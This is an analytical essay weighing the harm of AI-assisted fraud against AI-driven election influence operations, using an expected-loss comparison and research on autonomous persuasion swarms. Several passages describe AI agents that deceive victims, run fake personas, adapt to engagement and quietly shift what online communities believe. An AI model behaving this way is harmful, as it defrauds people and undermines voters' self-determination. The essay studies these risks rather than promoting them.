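Fraud does harm even without a close contest, because every successful scam takes money from someone. A thousand similar scams do roughly a thousand times as much damage as one, so the total harm from fraud is much easier to predict than the harm from an influence operation, which may achieve nothing for years and then affect a whole country.

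### Why the two harms resist a common measure

One could try to put both harms in dollars. Let L be the yearly loss from AI-assisted fraud, p the chance that an influence operation changes the winner of an election in a given year, and V the harm done if it does. The influence operation is then expected to do more harm when

p × V > L

People reported $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025. If an influence operation has a 3% chance of succeeding, its expected harm is greater than those losses when success would cause more than about $30 billion in harm. If the chance is 0.1%, success would have to cause more than $893 billion in harm.

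Nobody knows p, and V is even harder to agree on. A voter who prefers the new winner's policies may count the result as a benefit but still object that foreigners tricked other voters. That objection concerns people's right to decide for themselves, which has no market price. An operation can also damage trust in elections without changing who wins.

Dollar losses are also an incomplete measure of the harm fraud causes. A $10,000 loss that inconveniences one person can be a catastrophe for another. The total also doesn't include the shame victims feel or the suffering of trafficked workers whom scam companies force to write the messages.

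Fraud is also more likely to be reported than political deception, because most victims eventually discover that their money is gone, while people who come to believe a false political claim may never learn that it is false. In the study of expert persuaders, people's sense that a partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Fraud will therefore tend to look like the larger problem in reports, even if the true harms are similar. Political deception can also be harder to undo, since elections are rarely rerun, while banks can sometimes refund fraud victims.

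### Where the disagreement lies

The best case for worrying more about fraud is that a small improvement in a scam agent this year earns more money, which pays for more attempts and more learning next year. An influence agent with the same abilities may still be guessing what works, and its budget depends on a sponsor's willingness to keep funding it. Wei's principle supports the claim about learning, and Rid's account of the leaked files supports the claim about sponsors. The argument doesn't require influence operations to be harmless, and Rid doesn't conclude that they are.

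Schroeder and colleagues warn that agents could stay in online communities for long periods and gradually change what members say and believe, almost without anyone noticing. They say these harms depend on factors such as how platforms rank posts and what content earns money. Much of the danger they describe doesn't require good feedback signals, although their projection of rapid self-improvement does.

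Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, divide AI-enabled influence into four levels. At the first level, people use AI to write content, and at the second, they direct sets of fake personas. At the third, agents adapt to engagement, and at the fourth, agents revise their own intermediate goals. Only the third and fourth levels need feedback to work as described. Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are operating at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. They cite a state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, with no detectable loss of credibility.

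An increase in a campaign's output doesn't prove that its influence has grown. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

Both sides can accept that a payment is a clearer signal of success than a like. They disagree about whether the faster improvement it allows makes fraud more dangerous. People who expect most of the harm to come from what agents learn over the next few years have good reason to worry more about fraud. But anyone who expects it to come from large volumes of cheap content, better general models and a few close elections will not be much reassured that an influence agent can't measure its own success.
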